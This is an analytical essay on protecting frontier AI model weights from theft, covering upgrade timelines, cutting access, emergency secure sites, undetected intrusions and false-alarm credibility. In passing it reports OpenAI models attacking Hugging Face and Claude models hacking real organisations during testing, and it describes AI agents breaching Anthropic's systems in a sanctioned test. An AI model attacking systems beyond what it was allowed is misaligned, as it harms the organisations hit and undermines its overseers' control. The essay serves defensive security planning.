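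Planning an upgrade around past progress is also risky because estimates of that progress keep changing. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's earlier trends. During a two-year upgrade, the length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. A developer that designed its defences for the slower rate could finish on time and still be badly under-protected.

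### A better target and better burglars

A jump in a model's hacking ability increases both the harm from a theft and the chance of one. The model becomes more valuable to a thief, and attackers who obtain similar models become better at stealing it.

AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards for its tests, so the results are close to what a thief could do with the weights. OpenAI gives ordinary customers a more restricted version and offers a more permissive one only to approved security users. A thief with the weights would have the abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public and could use them against other AI developers, so a theft from one company may raise the rate of theft from the others.

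Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" ability, its highest danger rating for hacking. A model can earn this rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI also said it had done more work on its safeguards and security controls in response. That is better than waiting until after release, but the weights already existed when the tests raised the concern. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating, while the company's security was reportedly still no better than SL3. If such a model requires SL4 or SL5, its exposure window is open now.

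Most attackers don't yet have unrestricted access to a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. If open-weight models trailed it by the four to seven months that AISI measured in mid-2026, they would reach its level between March and June 2027, at least six months before the earliest date in the Task Force's target. But AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps. States may reach that level sooner with their own models. If the theft rate were 10 per cent a month instead of 5, the chance of theft during a six-month upgrade would rise from 26 to 45 per cent.

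There are early signs that attackers are using AI more. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers were soon issuing fixes at record rates, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks partly to cheap open-weight models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

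None of the weaknesses in those attacks were new, so an AI developer can stop many attacks of this kind by fixing known flaws promptly and protecting its passwords, without waiting for new buildings or chips. Defenders can use AI too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin (2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker can let a model try things and discard the failures, while a defender that lets a model change its network may bring down its own systems.

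### Cutting access

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can tighten security before the full upgrade is ready. The quickest way is to block most outgoing traffic and withdraw permission to use the weights from everyone who can manage without it.

Suppose cutting access takes two weeks to do properly and then reduces the theft rate from 5 to 1 per cent a month. The chance of theft over six months falls from 26 to about 8 per cent. If the theft would do 200 units of harm, as in the earlier examples, cutting access reduces the expected harm by about 36 units.

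When upgrading security, the developer should restrict outgoing traffic first. An intruder who sees permissions disappearing has a reason to copy the weights at once, which takes only an afternoon at a gigabit per second.

Restricting outbound traffic is much easier before a model is released, because the developer has no customers to cut off. After release, the company must either withdraw the model and lose the income, or keep sending out so much data that a theft could go unnoticed. Preparation also makes a large difference. Anthropic found that imposing traffic limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems. A company that has never done this may spend the first weeks of an emergency finding out which connections it can safely block.

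### Pausing the run

If a dangerous ability appears during training, the developer can stop the run. The model then stops becoming more capable, and its weights no longer have to be spread across thousands of connected chips. A two-terabyte copy fits on a single drive, so the developer can encrypt the saved copies and store them offline, where a remote attacker can't reach them.

Stopping the training run achieves much less if a thief can still take the latest saved copy. A pause is also expensive if it has to last as long as the security upgrade. After six months, a company that had a three-month lead would be three months behind, and its chips would have sat idle or done less valuable work. It could plausibly pause for a few weeks to cut access and close known gaps, but not for the years it would take to reach SL5 from scratch.

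### Moving the weights to an emergency site

A third possibility is to move the model to a small, heavily protected site and keep using it there. In the earlier example, ten chips could hold one copy. Staff could carry the weights to the site on encrypted drives, as the Task Force's draft already requires for large transfers between protected sites.

The pilot facilities that Nevo proposes would also serve as "emergency" sites of this kind. They could run finished models but not train them. The US Department of Defense or Department of Energy would arrange for them. Engineers would use them to test security technology and train staff before the government built full-scale SL5 facilities. The pilot sites would also run sensitive work for government clients.

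The proposal addresses the mismatch between slow upgrades and fast theft because the secure site would be built before anyone needed it. Suppose a developer needs two years to upgrade its security and faces a 5 per cent chance of theft each month. If it can move the weights after one month to a site where the monthly chance is 0.5 per cent, the chance of theft over the two years falls from 70 to about 15 per cent. A third of the remaining risk comes from the first month, so the developer would benefit considerably from restricting access while it prepared the move.

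A small secure site can't replace a company's normal data centres. It might run a hundred copies of a model for researchers and selected customers, when the company had planned to serve millions of people. The company would also have to delete every other copy, including backups, versions saved late in training and copies on test machines, because a thief who found one wouldn't need to attack the secure site. Some companies might hesitate to report a dangerous ability if they expected to lose most of the model's income by doing so.

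The government could also run short of space at its site. The leading developers are only months apart, so several may reach the same dangerous ability at almost the same time and all need room there. The site would then hold several of the world's most valuable models, giving states an even stronger reason to attack it.

Moving model weights in a hurry creates its own risks. AISI had five months and expert help to build and secure Zero Energy, and still gave the models more access than it intended. A company moving its weights within days is at least as likely to make a mistake. Rehearsing the move with a harmless model would help, and a developer could do this during one of the quarterly exercises Nevo recommends, in which government hackers attack important AI systems.

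No such emergency site exists yet. Nevo writes that no facility today can make full use of a frontier model while defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. For now, developers must rely mainly on cutting access and pausing, which they can do without the government. Even a perfect site would protect the weights only if nobody had already copied them, and a developer moving its model there might not know whether anyone had.

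## What developers cannot learn from thefts they never notice

When a new security control makes engineers wait for approval, they notice on the first day and complain. A developer may never notice a theft, because a spy has good reason to hide it. A developer that relies on experience will therefore learn far more about how much its security hinders work than about what it prevents.

### What a quiet year is worth

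Suppose a developer thinks there was a 30 per cent chance that someone would steal its weights last year, and a 30 per cent chance that its staff would notice a theft. The staff noticed nothing. Out of 1,000 developers with these odds, 300 would lose their weights, and 210 of those would not notice. The other 700 would have no theft. So 910 developers would notice nothing, and 210 of them, or 23 per cent, would have lost their weights. Noticing nothing should lower the developer's estimate only from 30 to 23 per cent.

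If p is the original estimate and d is the chance of noticing a theft, Bayes' rule gives the estimate after a quiet year as

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Chance of noticing a theft | Estimated chance of theft after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

A manager who assumes that no known theft means no theft would put the chance of theft at zero in every row, which is nearly right for the last row but much too low for the first three.

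The developer also wants to know whether its defences will hold next year. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that thieves can beat them. If they can, the chance of theft is 60 per cent a year, and otherwise it is zero. If the developer would notice 90 per cent of thefts, one year with no noticed theft lowers the probability that its defences are beatable from 50 to 32 per cent. If it would notice only 30 per cent, it needs about four such years to reach the same figure. By then it will have replaced the model several times, and attackers will have new tools.

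### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives some idea of how long organisations take to notice a break-in. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, investigates break-ins for the victims. In the cases it worked on in 2025, intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone found out, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, while copying a model's weights over a fast connection takes hours.

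Even 122 days is probably too low, because Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody eventually found.

The victims' own staff were the first to find evidence in 52 per cent of cases. Outsiders told the victim in 34 per cent, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14 per cent, often to demand a ransom. A spy who wants to keep the theft of weights secret won't tell the victim. If the cases that attackers announced are excluded, outsiders told the victim in about 40 per cent of the remaining cases.

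Spies stay hidden partly by choosing machines that nobody watches. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that routers and similar network equipment usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. These devices also store very little data, so investigators find few traces. An intruder on one can read passwords as they pass through and may never need to touch a better-guarded machine.

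Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep activity logs for 90 days, so when they discovered an intrusion of that length, their logs would cover less than a quarter of it. An AI developer in this position would know about the break-in but might never learn whether the intruder had taken the weights.

The SolarWinds campaign shows that a state can keep many victims unaware of a breach for months. From March 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service used tampered updates to SolarWinds' network software to get into American government agencies and companies. The campaign became public only that December, after the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own hacking tools and traced it to one of the updates. A breached agency that reviewed its security in November could have reported no intrusions that year.

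### Why weak security can look safe

The weaknesses that let a thief in often also stop the developer from noticing. Suppose one developer has a 50 per cent chance of theft each year and would notice 10 per cent of thefts. A second, with better defences and monitoring, has a 10 per cent chance of theft and would notice 80 per cent of thefts. The first is five times as likely to have its weights stolen, but it is less likely to have a theft to report, because its chance of discovering one in a given year is 5 per cent and the second's is 8 per cent.

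A year without a detected theft should reassure only the second developer, whose estimate of the chance that someone has stolen its weights falls to 2 per cent. The first developer should still put that chance at 47 per cent.

Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. If the first developer raised its chance of noticing a theft when one happens from 10 to 80 per cent and changed nothing else, its chance of discovering a theft in a given year would rise from 5 to 40 per cent. A board that judged its security team by the number of known incidents would punish the team for improving its monitoring.

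### Giving up on what hurt

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves as well as hot ones. Denrell and March (2001) generalized this in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showing that anyone who learns by repeating what worked becomes biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that this happens because people who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it stop choosing it and never do.

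The theory mostly predicts too much caution, because a risky option is more likely to produce an early bad result that leads people to abandon it. For weight security, it may predict too little. Strict controls disrupt work immediately, and a developer that drops them after two bad weeks won't learn whether its engineers would have adapted by the third month. Light security seems fine from day to day, even after a theft, if nobody notices it.

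Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (2009) shows how strong the tendency can be. In one task, 42 students in Kyoto chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points, while the other had an 80 per cent chance of giving 4 points and otherwise gave nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students could learn this only by pressing the buttons, and they saw only the result of the one they pressed. They chose the better button 48 per cent of the time, and three of them pressed it exactly once. Earlier experiments with the same payoffs found 63 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

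Fujikawa thinks two habits worked against each other. Students tended to avoid a button after it gave them nothing. But people also judge from small samples, which often contain no rare results. For example, someone who judges the better button by its last five presses has a one in three chance of remembering no zeros.

Fujikawa's students saw every payoff of zero, but a developer that doesn't notice a theft sees what looks like an ordinary good day. With no painful memory to make it cautious, it is left with only the habit of neglecting rare losses.

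### When a narrow escape makes people bolder

Even a developer that notices an intrusion may draw the wrong conclusion if the intruder fails to reach the weights. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied events in which only chance prevented a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated managers whose missions narrowly escaped failure about the same as those whose missions succeeded, and both groups' ratings differed significantly from those of managers whose missions failed.

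In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt that the danger was smaller, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of its probability. So if a company asks its security staff to estimate the probability of a theft, the estimate may stay the same while the managers who read it become more relaxed.

The effect seems to depend on how people interpret the near miss. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) cites later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found the effect when people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In one of two experiments in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, however, a previous near miss made people choose safer responses when the choices were framed as gains. We therefore shouldn't assume that every near miss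 makes a security team careless.

### Cathedral and Hugging Face

Anthropic had to interpret such an event in October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, under a company programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses and report them. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through ordinary business software from other suppliers. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

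Anthropic says Cathedral's AI agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day.

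This is good evidence that Anthropic's monitoring works to some extent, and that its own software is harder to attack than its suppliers'. But the monitoring flagged only "some" of the activity, and a spy would not have reported the rest. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all its testing, so Anthropic may be unsure how much it missed. A real spy could have used the messages about advanced models to choose which weights to steal.

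Anthropic added that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the same weaknesses. How reassuring this is depends on how likely its records were to show such exploitation. If there was a 20 per cent chance that someone else had exploited the weaknesses, and a 50 per cent chance that the company would then have found traces, finding none lowers the chance that someone did to 11 per cent.

Other developers probably have similar security gaps that nobody has reported. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, called the risk of connecting outside software to company systems an enormous problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

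In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI said afterwards that its own models had carried out the attack. The public therefore heard about the attack first from the victim, though the order of the announcements doesn't prove that OpenAI also learned of it from Hugging Face.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. Chowdhary notes that in July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organisations during its own tests. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that it revealed a fourth in September. An official count of incidents is best read as a minimum.

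Nobody has reported a theft of weights in any of these cases, but a developer that can miss what its models do on other people's networks may also miss what an intruder does on its own network.

### Measuring the chance of noticing

The Bayes calculation depends on the chance of noticing a theft, and a developer can measure this by staging thefts. It can hire an outside red team, a group that attacks with permission, to try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights, and keep the test secret from the people on duty. Brundage wants well-funded teams to repeat such tests often. Mandiant recommends timing how long the defenders take to detect and respond to the attack.

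A few staged thefts give only a rough estimate of how often defenders notice a theft. If they notice three of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. If they had put the chance of a theft during the year at 30 per cent, detecting none would lower it to between 13 and 29 per cent. Their detection rate against spies is probably lower than the measured one, because a state can wait for months while a red team has a deadline.

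Practice may help ordinary employees less. Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues (2025) studied simulated phishing attacks, fake messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords, at 670 small and medium-sized companies with 33,000 employees in total. The simulated attacks had only an unsystematic, short-term effect on how well people spotted threats. Most of the companies were not technology companies of the kind that train frontier models, but the result is a reason to rely more on monitoring than on employees' vigilance.

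Decoys can raise the chance that a developer notices a theft. The developer places files that look like weights where nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any attempt to copy one is suspicious. If there are nine decoys for each real file and an intruder can't tell them apart, the intruder has a 90 per cent chance of opening a decoy first. But a skilled intruder would watch which file the servers load, and an insider may already know which files are real. Decoys work best against an intruder who has just gained access and is still exploring the system.

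Keeping logs for longer lets a developer look for thefts it missed years earlier. Mandiant advises keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending copies immediately to a central store, because intruders erase the originals. When another victim publishes the traces a spy left behind, the developer can search its old logs for them.

That only helps if victims publish. Suppose five similar developers each have a 30 per cent chance of theft a year and notice 30 per cent of thefts. On its own, each would discover a theft about once every 11 years. If they shared every discovery, all five would hear of one in less than three years on average. But a company that admits a theft may face lawsuits and lose customers, while its rivals learn from it without taking those risks. A confidential exchange would reduce this problem, though members might still hold back the most embarrassing cases.

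A developer can also mark its weights so that it can recognise a stolen copy. For example, it can train each internal copy to give an odd answer to a different secret question. If the model later appears under another name, the developer can ask the questions and may learn which copy leaked. This could expose a criminal who sells access or an insider who publishes the file, but not a government that runs the model on its own closed network. Further training might also remove the mark.

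### When no evidence counts as evidence

The possibility of unseen thefts also gives security staff an argument that nobody can refute. They can cite any incident as proof of the danger and the absence of incidents as proof that attackers are hiding well, which lets a security chief defend any control indefinitely.

If discovering a theft would raise the estimated probability of a theft, then not discovering one must lower it, at least slightly. In the first example, the developer has a 9 per cent chance of discovering a theft, which would raise its estimate to 100 per cent, and a 91 per cent chance of a quiet year, which would lower it to 23 per cent. The weighted average of the two is the original 30 per cent. A quiet year would leave the estimate unchanged only if the developer's monitoring had no chance of noticing a theft.

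Managers can therefore ask the security team at the start of the year how likely it would be to notice a theft, and hold the team to that estimate. After a year with no detected thefts, a team that said 90 per cent should be more willing to accept lighter controls than one that said 10 per cent. The lower estimate is a good reason to improve monitoring, but a much weaker reason to keep any particular existing control.

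The hot stove effect can also keep a developer too strict. After a bad breach, it may adopt heavy controls and never try lighter ones again, so it can't find out whether they would have been enough. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces this bias but also makes people persist longer with options that really are poor. A fixed three-month trial for every control would have the same drawback, because the developer would keep the bad ones for three months too. Lighter controls are riskier to try, but the developer can test them on an old model that free alternatives have already surpassed, and have a red team attack it.

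## False alarms and the loss of credibility

A developer that tightens security for a model that turns out to be ordinary may find its staff less willing to accept strict controls for the next one. In the example with three security levels, the developer should choose the high level once the chance of danger passes 13.8 per cent. If it does this for a hundred models, each with a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 86 will turn out to be ordinary. Even a sound rule produces many false alarms, so before adopting the rule the developer should estimate how much trust they will lose it.

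### How many false alarms to expect

| Chance that each model is dangerous | Unnecessary precautions per 100 | Chance that the first five are all unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 86 | 47% |
| 30% | 70 | 17% |
| 50% | 50 | 3% |

Many models will be well above the threshold, so the overall share of false alarms should be lower than 86 per cent. If the chances of danger ranged evenly from 14 to 50 per cent, about 68 precautions in 100 would be unnecessary.

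Most employees see how the precautions turn out but can't check the estimates behind them. An engineer might start out thinking the security team is equally likely to be accurate, in which case 14 per cent of its warnings come true, or alarmist, in which case 2 per cent do. After five false alarms in a row, the engineer should put the chance that the team is accurate at 34 per cent, down from 50. This inference is reasonable, and it lowers the engineer's trust in the team even if the team made no mistakes.

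The developer can include the loss of credibility in its calculation. If each false alarm does 2 units of damage by making later precautions harder to introduce, the threshold for high security rises from 13.8 to about 17 per cent. At 5 units, it rises to about 22 per cent. The developer would then accept slightly more risk with the current model so that people believe its warnings about the next one. But missing a real danger also reduces trust, and including that loss would lower the threshold again.

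### Shocks, alarms and icy roads

When false alarms make people respond less to later warnings, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. In experiments published in 1984, Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock. Three warnings led up to the shock, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. After Breznitz cancelled a threat, the volunteers feared the next one less and did less to protect themselves.

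In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them. An employee who treated security rules this way would follow only about one in seven of the rules introduced when the chance of danger was 14 per cent. That would be a poor strategy, because whether a rule is worth following depends on how bad the danger is as well as how likely it is.

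The experiment closest to a developer's decision is about salting roads. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Salting cost money, but there was a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer aid, and some also saw the probability of freezing.

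InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment with 354 participants. They followed advice less, and made worse decisions, when it had produced many false alarms. The effect was significant but moderate. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but giving participants the probability made them follow the advice more and improved their decisions.

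### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested whether false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries by comparing tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). It controlled for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

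Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less readily, but they then miss more tornadoes. American forecasters had done this by 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his and Sutter's estimates suggested that having fewer false alarms would prevent about as many casualties as missing more tornadoes would cause, so moving the warning threshold in either direction would save few lives.

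Other studies find little or no cry-wolf effect. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents research by Dow and Susan Cutter on Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which threatened the Carolinas in 1996. Bertha was a false alarm for South Carolina residents because it came ashore in North Carolina, but this had little influence on whether they evacuated for Fran.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States about tornado alerts. People in areas with more false warnings were no less likely to report having taken shelter or other protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report doing so. About 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess them.

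These answers are weaker evidence than deaths and injuries, because people may misremember their actions or overstate their caution. The false alarm ratio was also high almost everywhere in the survey, averaging about 87 per cent, which makes its effect hard to detect. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier survey of 804 people, by Trainor and colleagues, found less protective action in counties with more false alarms.

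### Why the results differ

People can only lose trust over false alarms they know about. Participants in the laboratory saw every false alarm. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated, on average, that 39 per cent of tornado warnings in their area were false, which was less than half the true figure, and their estimates barely correlated with the real ratios. Many had probably forgotten warnings that barely disrupted them, or never noticed them.

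People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When a hurricane hits the next state instead, residents can see that the threat was real and may conclude that they were lucky. In Breznitz's experiments, no shock followed a cancelled threat, so volunteers had less reason to think they had escaped anything. The effect of a false alarm on credibility therefore depends on why the alarm was false, as the near-miss studies also suggest.

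The studies also measure different things. A volunteer who feels less afraid in a study may still take shelter from a real tornado, because being wrong would be much more dangerous. The casualty figures avoid this problem, but areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure.

A company's staff are more like the laboratory participants than the public. They live with a strict control every day and usually hear when tests clear the model. Following the control is also a far greater burden than the few minutes most people spend sheltering from a tornado. A developer should therefore expect some cry-wolf effect among its staff, even if the public is fairly forgiving. But a company issues far fewer warnings than a weather service, and an employee can't ignore a blocked network connection. Lost trust is more likely to lead to pressure on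 managers, attempts to get around the rules, and resignations.

False alarms about model security are also harder to recognize afterwards than false alarms about hurricanes. A hurricane warning doesn't stop the hurricane, so everyone finds out whether the threat was real. If strong security protects a dangerous model, no disaster follows, and from outside this looks the same as a false alarm. The developer can correct that impression only by sharing test results, which may be too sensitive to publish.

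### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known alleged false alarm in AI. The company withheld the model's weights because people might download and misuse them, not because it feared theft, but the effect on its credibility is relevant to both concerns.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI released only a much smaller version of the model. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

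In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time. Its report on the policy, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the intervals gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits before releasing the next version.

Outside research gave some support to the original fears. In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. But by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it kept it from fewer and fewer people. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, made the same point in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), though she thought the precedent might be useful. Vanya Cohen, who had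 recreated the model, said that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The company conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, so misuse may have gone unnoticed. Still, the harm it had feared was not apparent in those nine months, even though people could download fairly capable versions for part of that time.

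The warning about GPT-2 was arguably more premature than wrong. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 reflection on the decision by Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it was made and later joined Anthropic. His lesson was that someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

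OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did little harm, since the company published the model within a year, but the damage to its credibility lasted longer. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI later suggested in a post about safety that its fears had been overblown and that some of its critics had been right. Brundage, who had worked on the release and since left the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. Commentators were still citing GPT-2 when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026.

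### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Trent quotes the company's explanation in *Anthropic's Mythos* and asks whether the announcement was carefully crafted hype.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "fear-based marketing" and an excuse for Anthropic to concentrate power, but Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* notes that OpenAI was following the same approach. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback*, some developers argued that large models are expensive to run and that Anthropic was presenting a way to control costs as a safety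 decision. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the decision to GPT-2's release and concluded that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt".

A company can have a real safety reason, save computing power and enjoy the attention all at once, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. But they can check whether the danger was real, and both AISI's tests and the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that defenders reportedly found support Anthropic's claim that it was. That number comes from Anthropic's own employees, but so many flaws would be hard to invent because software makers have to fix them.

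The main difference from GPT-2 is that in 2026 the software makers could examine the flaws for themselves, so they didn't have to trust Anthropic's description. In 2019 the danger depended on how people would use convincing text, which OpenAI couldn't test in advance. The GPT-2 episode made commentators more suspicious, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the defenders from acting in 2026.

The restriction on this class of model was also temporary. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that security staff had been preparing since April for attacks that use AI. If few such attacks had followed, critics might have called the episode a false alarm, even though the preparation might have prevented more.

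### Staff, governments and the public

A developer can lose credibility with one audience and keep it with another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many machine learning researchers saw the GPT-2 announcement as a deliberate attempt at hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it. Withholding the model denied the researchers something they wanted to study, but it gave the policy specialists a test case without taking anything from them.

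Staff lose the most from an unnecessary control and are best able to judge whether it is needed. They may forgive a security team that acted on a reasonable estimate, but probably not one that hid the evidence or blamed them, as the director of Los Alamos blamed staff over disks that had never existed. When tests show that a model doesn't need the controls, a developer can do a lot to keep staff's trust by sharing the results and lifting the controls that same week.

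A developer may have the opposite problem with governments, which may act on its warnings more forcefully than it wants. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, citing national security. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks a reversal*). Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. By 1 July the Commerce Department had agreed to let them return, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

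Anthropic's earlier warnings may have made such an order easier to justify, though that is a guess. A company that has described its models as a danger to critical software will have trouble persuading officials that they are overreacting. If it then plays down the danger, officials may wonder which account to believe the next time.

Securing a developer's weights requires nothing of the public, so a cry-wolf effect among the public matters less for the security of any one model. It matters more if the company later wants political support for costly measures, such as taxpayer-funded secure facilities. A reputation for caution also makes failures more damaging. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* warns that a company that stresses safety raises its own burden of proof, because people will tolerate fewer lapses from it.

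### Stating the odds and an end date

A developer that announces "this model is dangerous" is wrong if the model turns out to be ordinary. If it instead says there is a 14 per cent chance of danger, it has already implied that the model is probably ordinary. The road-salting experiment suggests that people follow advice more often, and make better decisions with it, when it includes a probability. A developer that can't give a single figure can still give an honest range, such as 5 to 20 per cent, so that people expect many false alarms.

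Outsiders can't quickly check such a figure. Even if each model really has a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of the first twenty will be. A company that trains two major models a year would take ten years to train twenty. It could earn trust sooner by forecasting narrower results, such as whether its next model will complete a particular hacking test, because people would learn the answer within months.

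Calling a measure provisional also helps, provided the developer reviews it. OpenAI promised to return to the GPT-2 decision in six months and did so in August, with new evidence and a larger release. This made the later releases look like steps in a plan, when they might otherwise have looked like a retreat under criticism. Still, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

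An announced end date lets staff plan around a control and makes lifting it routine. But if the tests run late, the developer must either extend the control, which looks like a broken promise, or lift it without knowing whether the model is dangerous. If the date is public, a thief can also wait until the control ends. It is usually better to tell staff which test results will end the control and when managers will next review it, and to keep those details inside the company.

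### Choosing quiet security

Many measures that protect weights need no public explanation. Customers don't notice whether one or two people must approve access to a file, so if the second approval proves unnecessary, only staff will remember it as a false alarm. Saying little also helps security, because thieves can learn which weights to steal from a public warning that a model is exceptionally dangerous.

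A public warning is worth the risk to credibility mainly when outsiders need to act on it. Software makers had to know about Mythos Preview's abilities to fix their flaws in time, and the public can't prepare for a stolen model that it has never heard of. Even then, the developer can keep the warning narrow. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* found that county-wide tornado warnings took up an average of 234 million person-hours of Americans' time a year between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. Forecasters now warn only the area in a storm's path, which alarms far fewer people who were never at risk. A developer can similarly restrict only the teams that handle weights.

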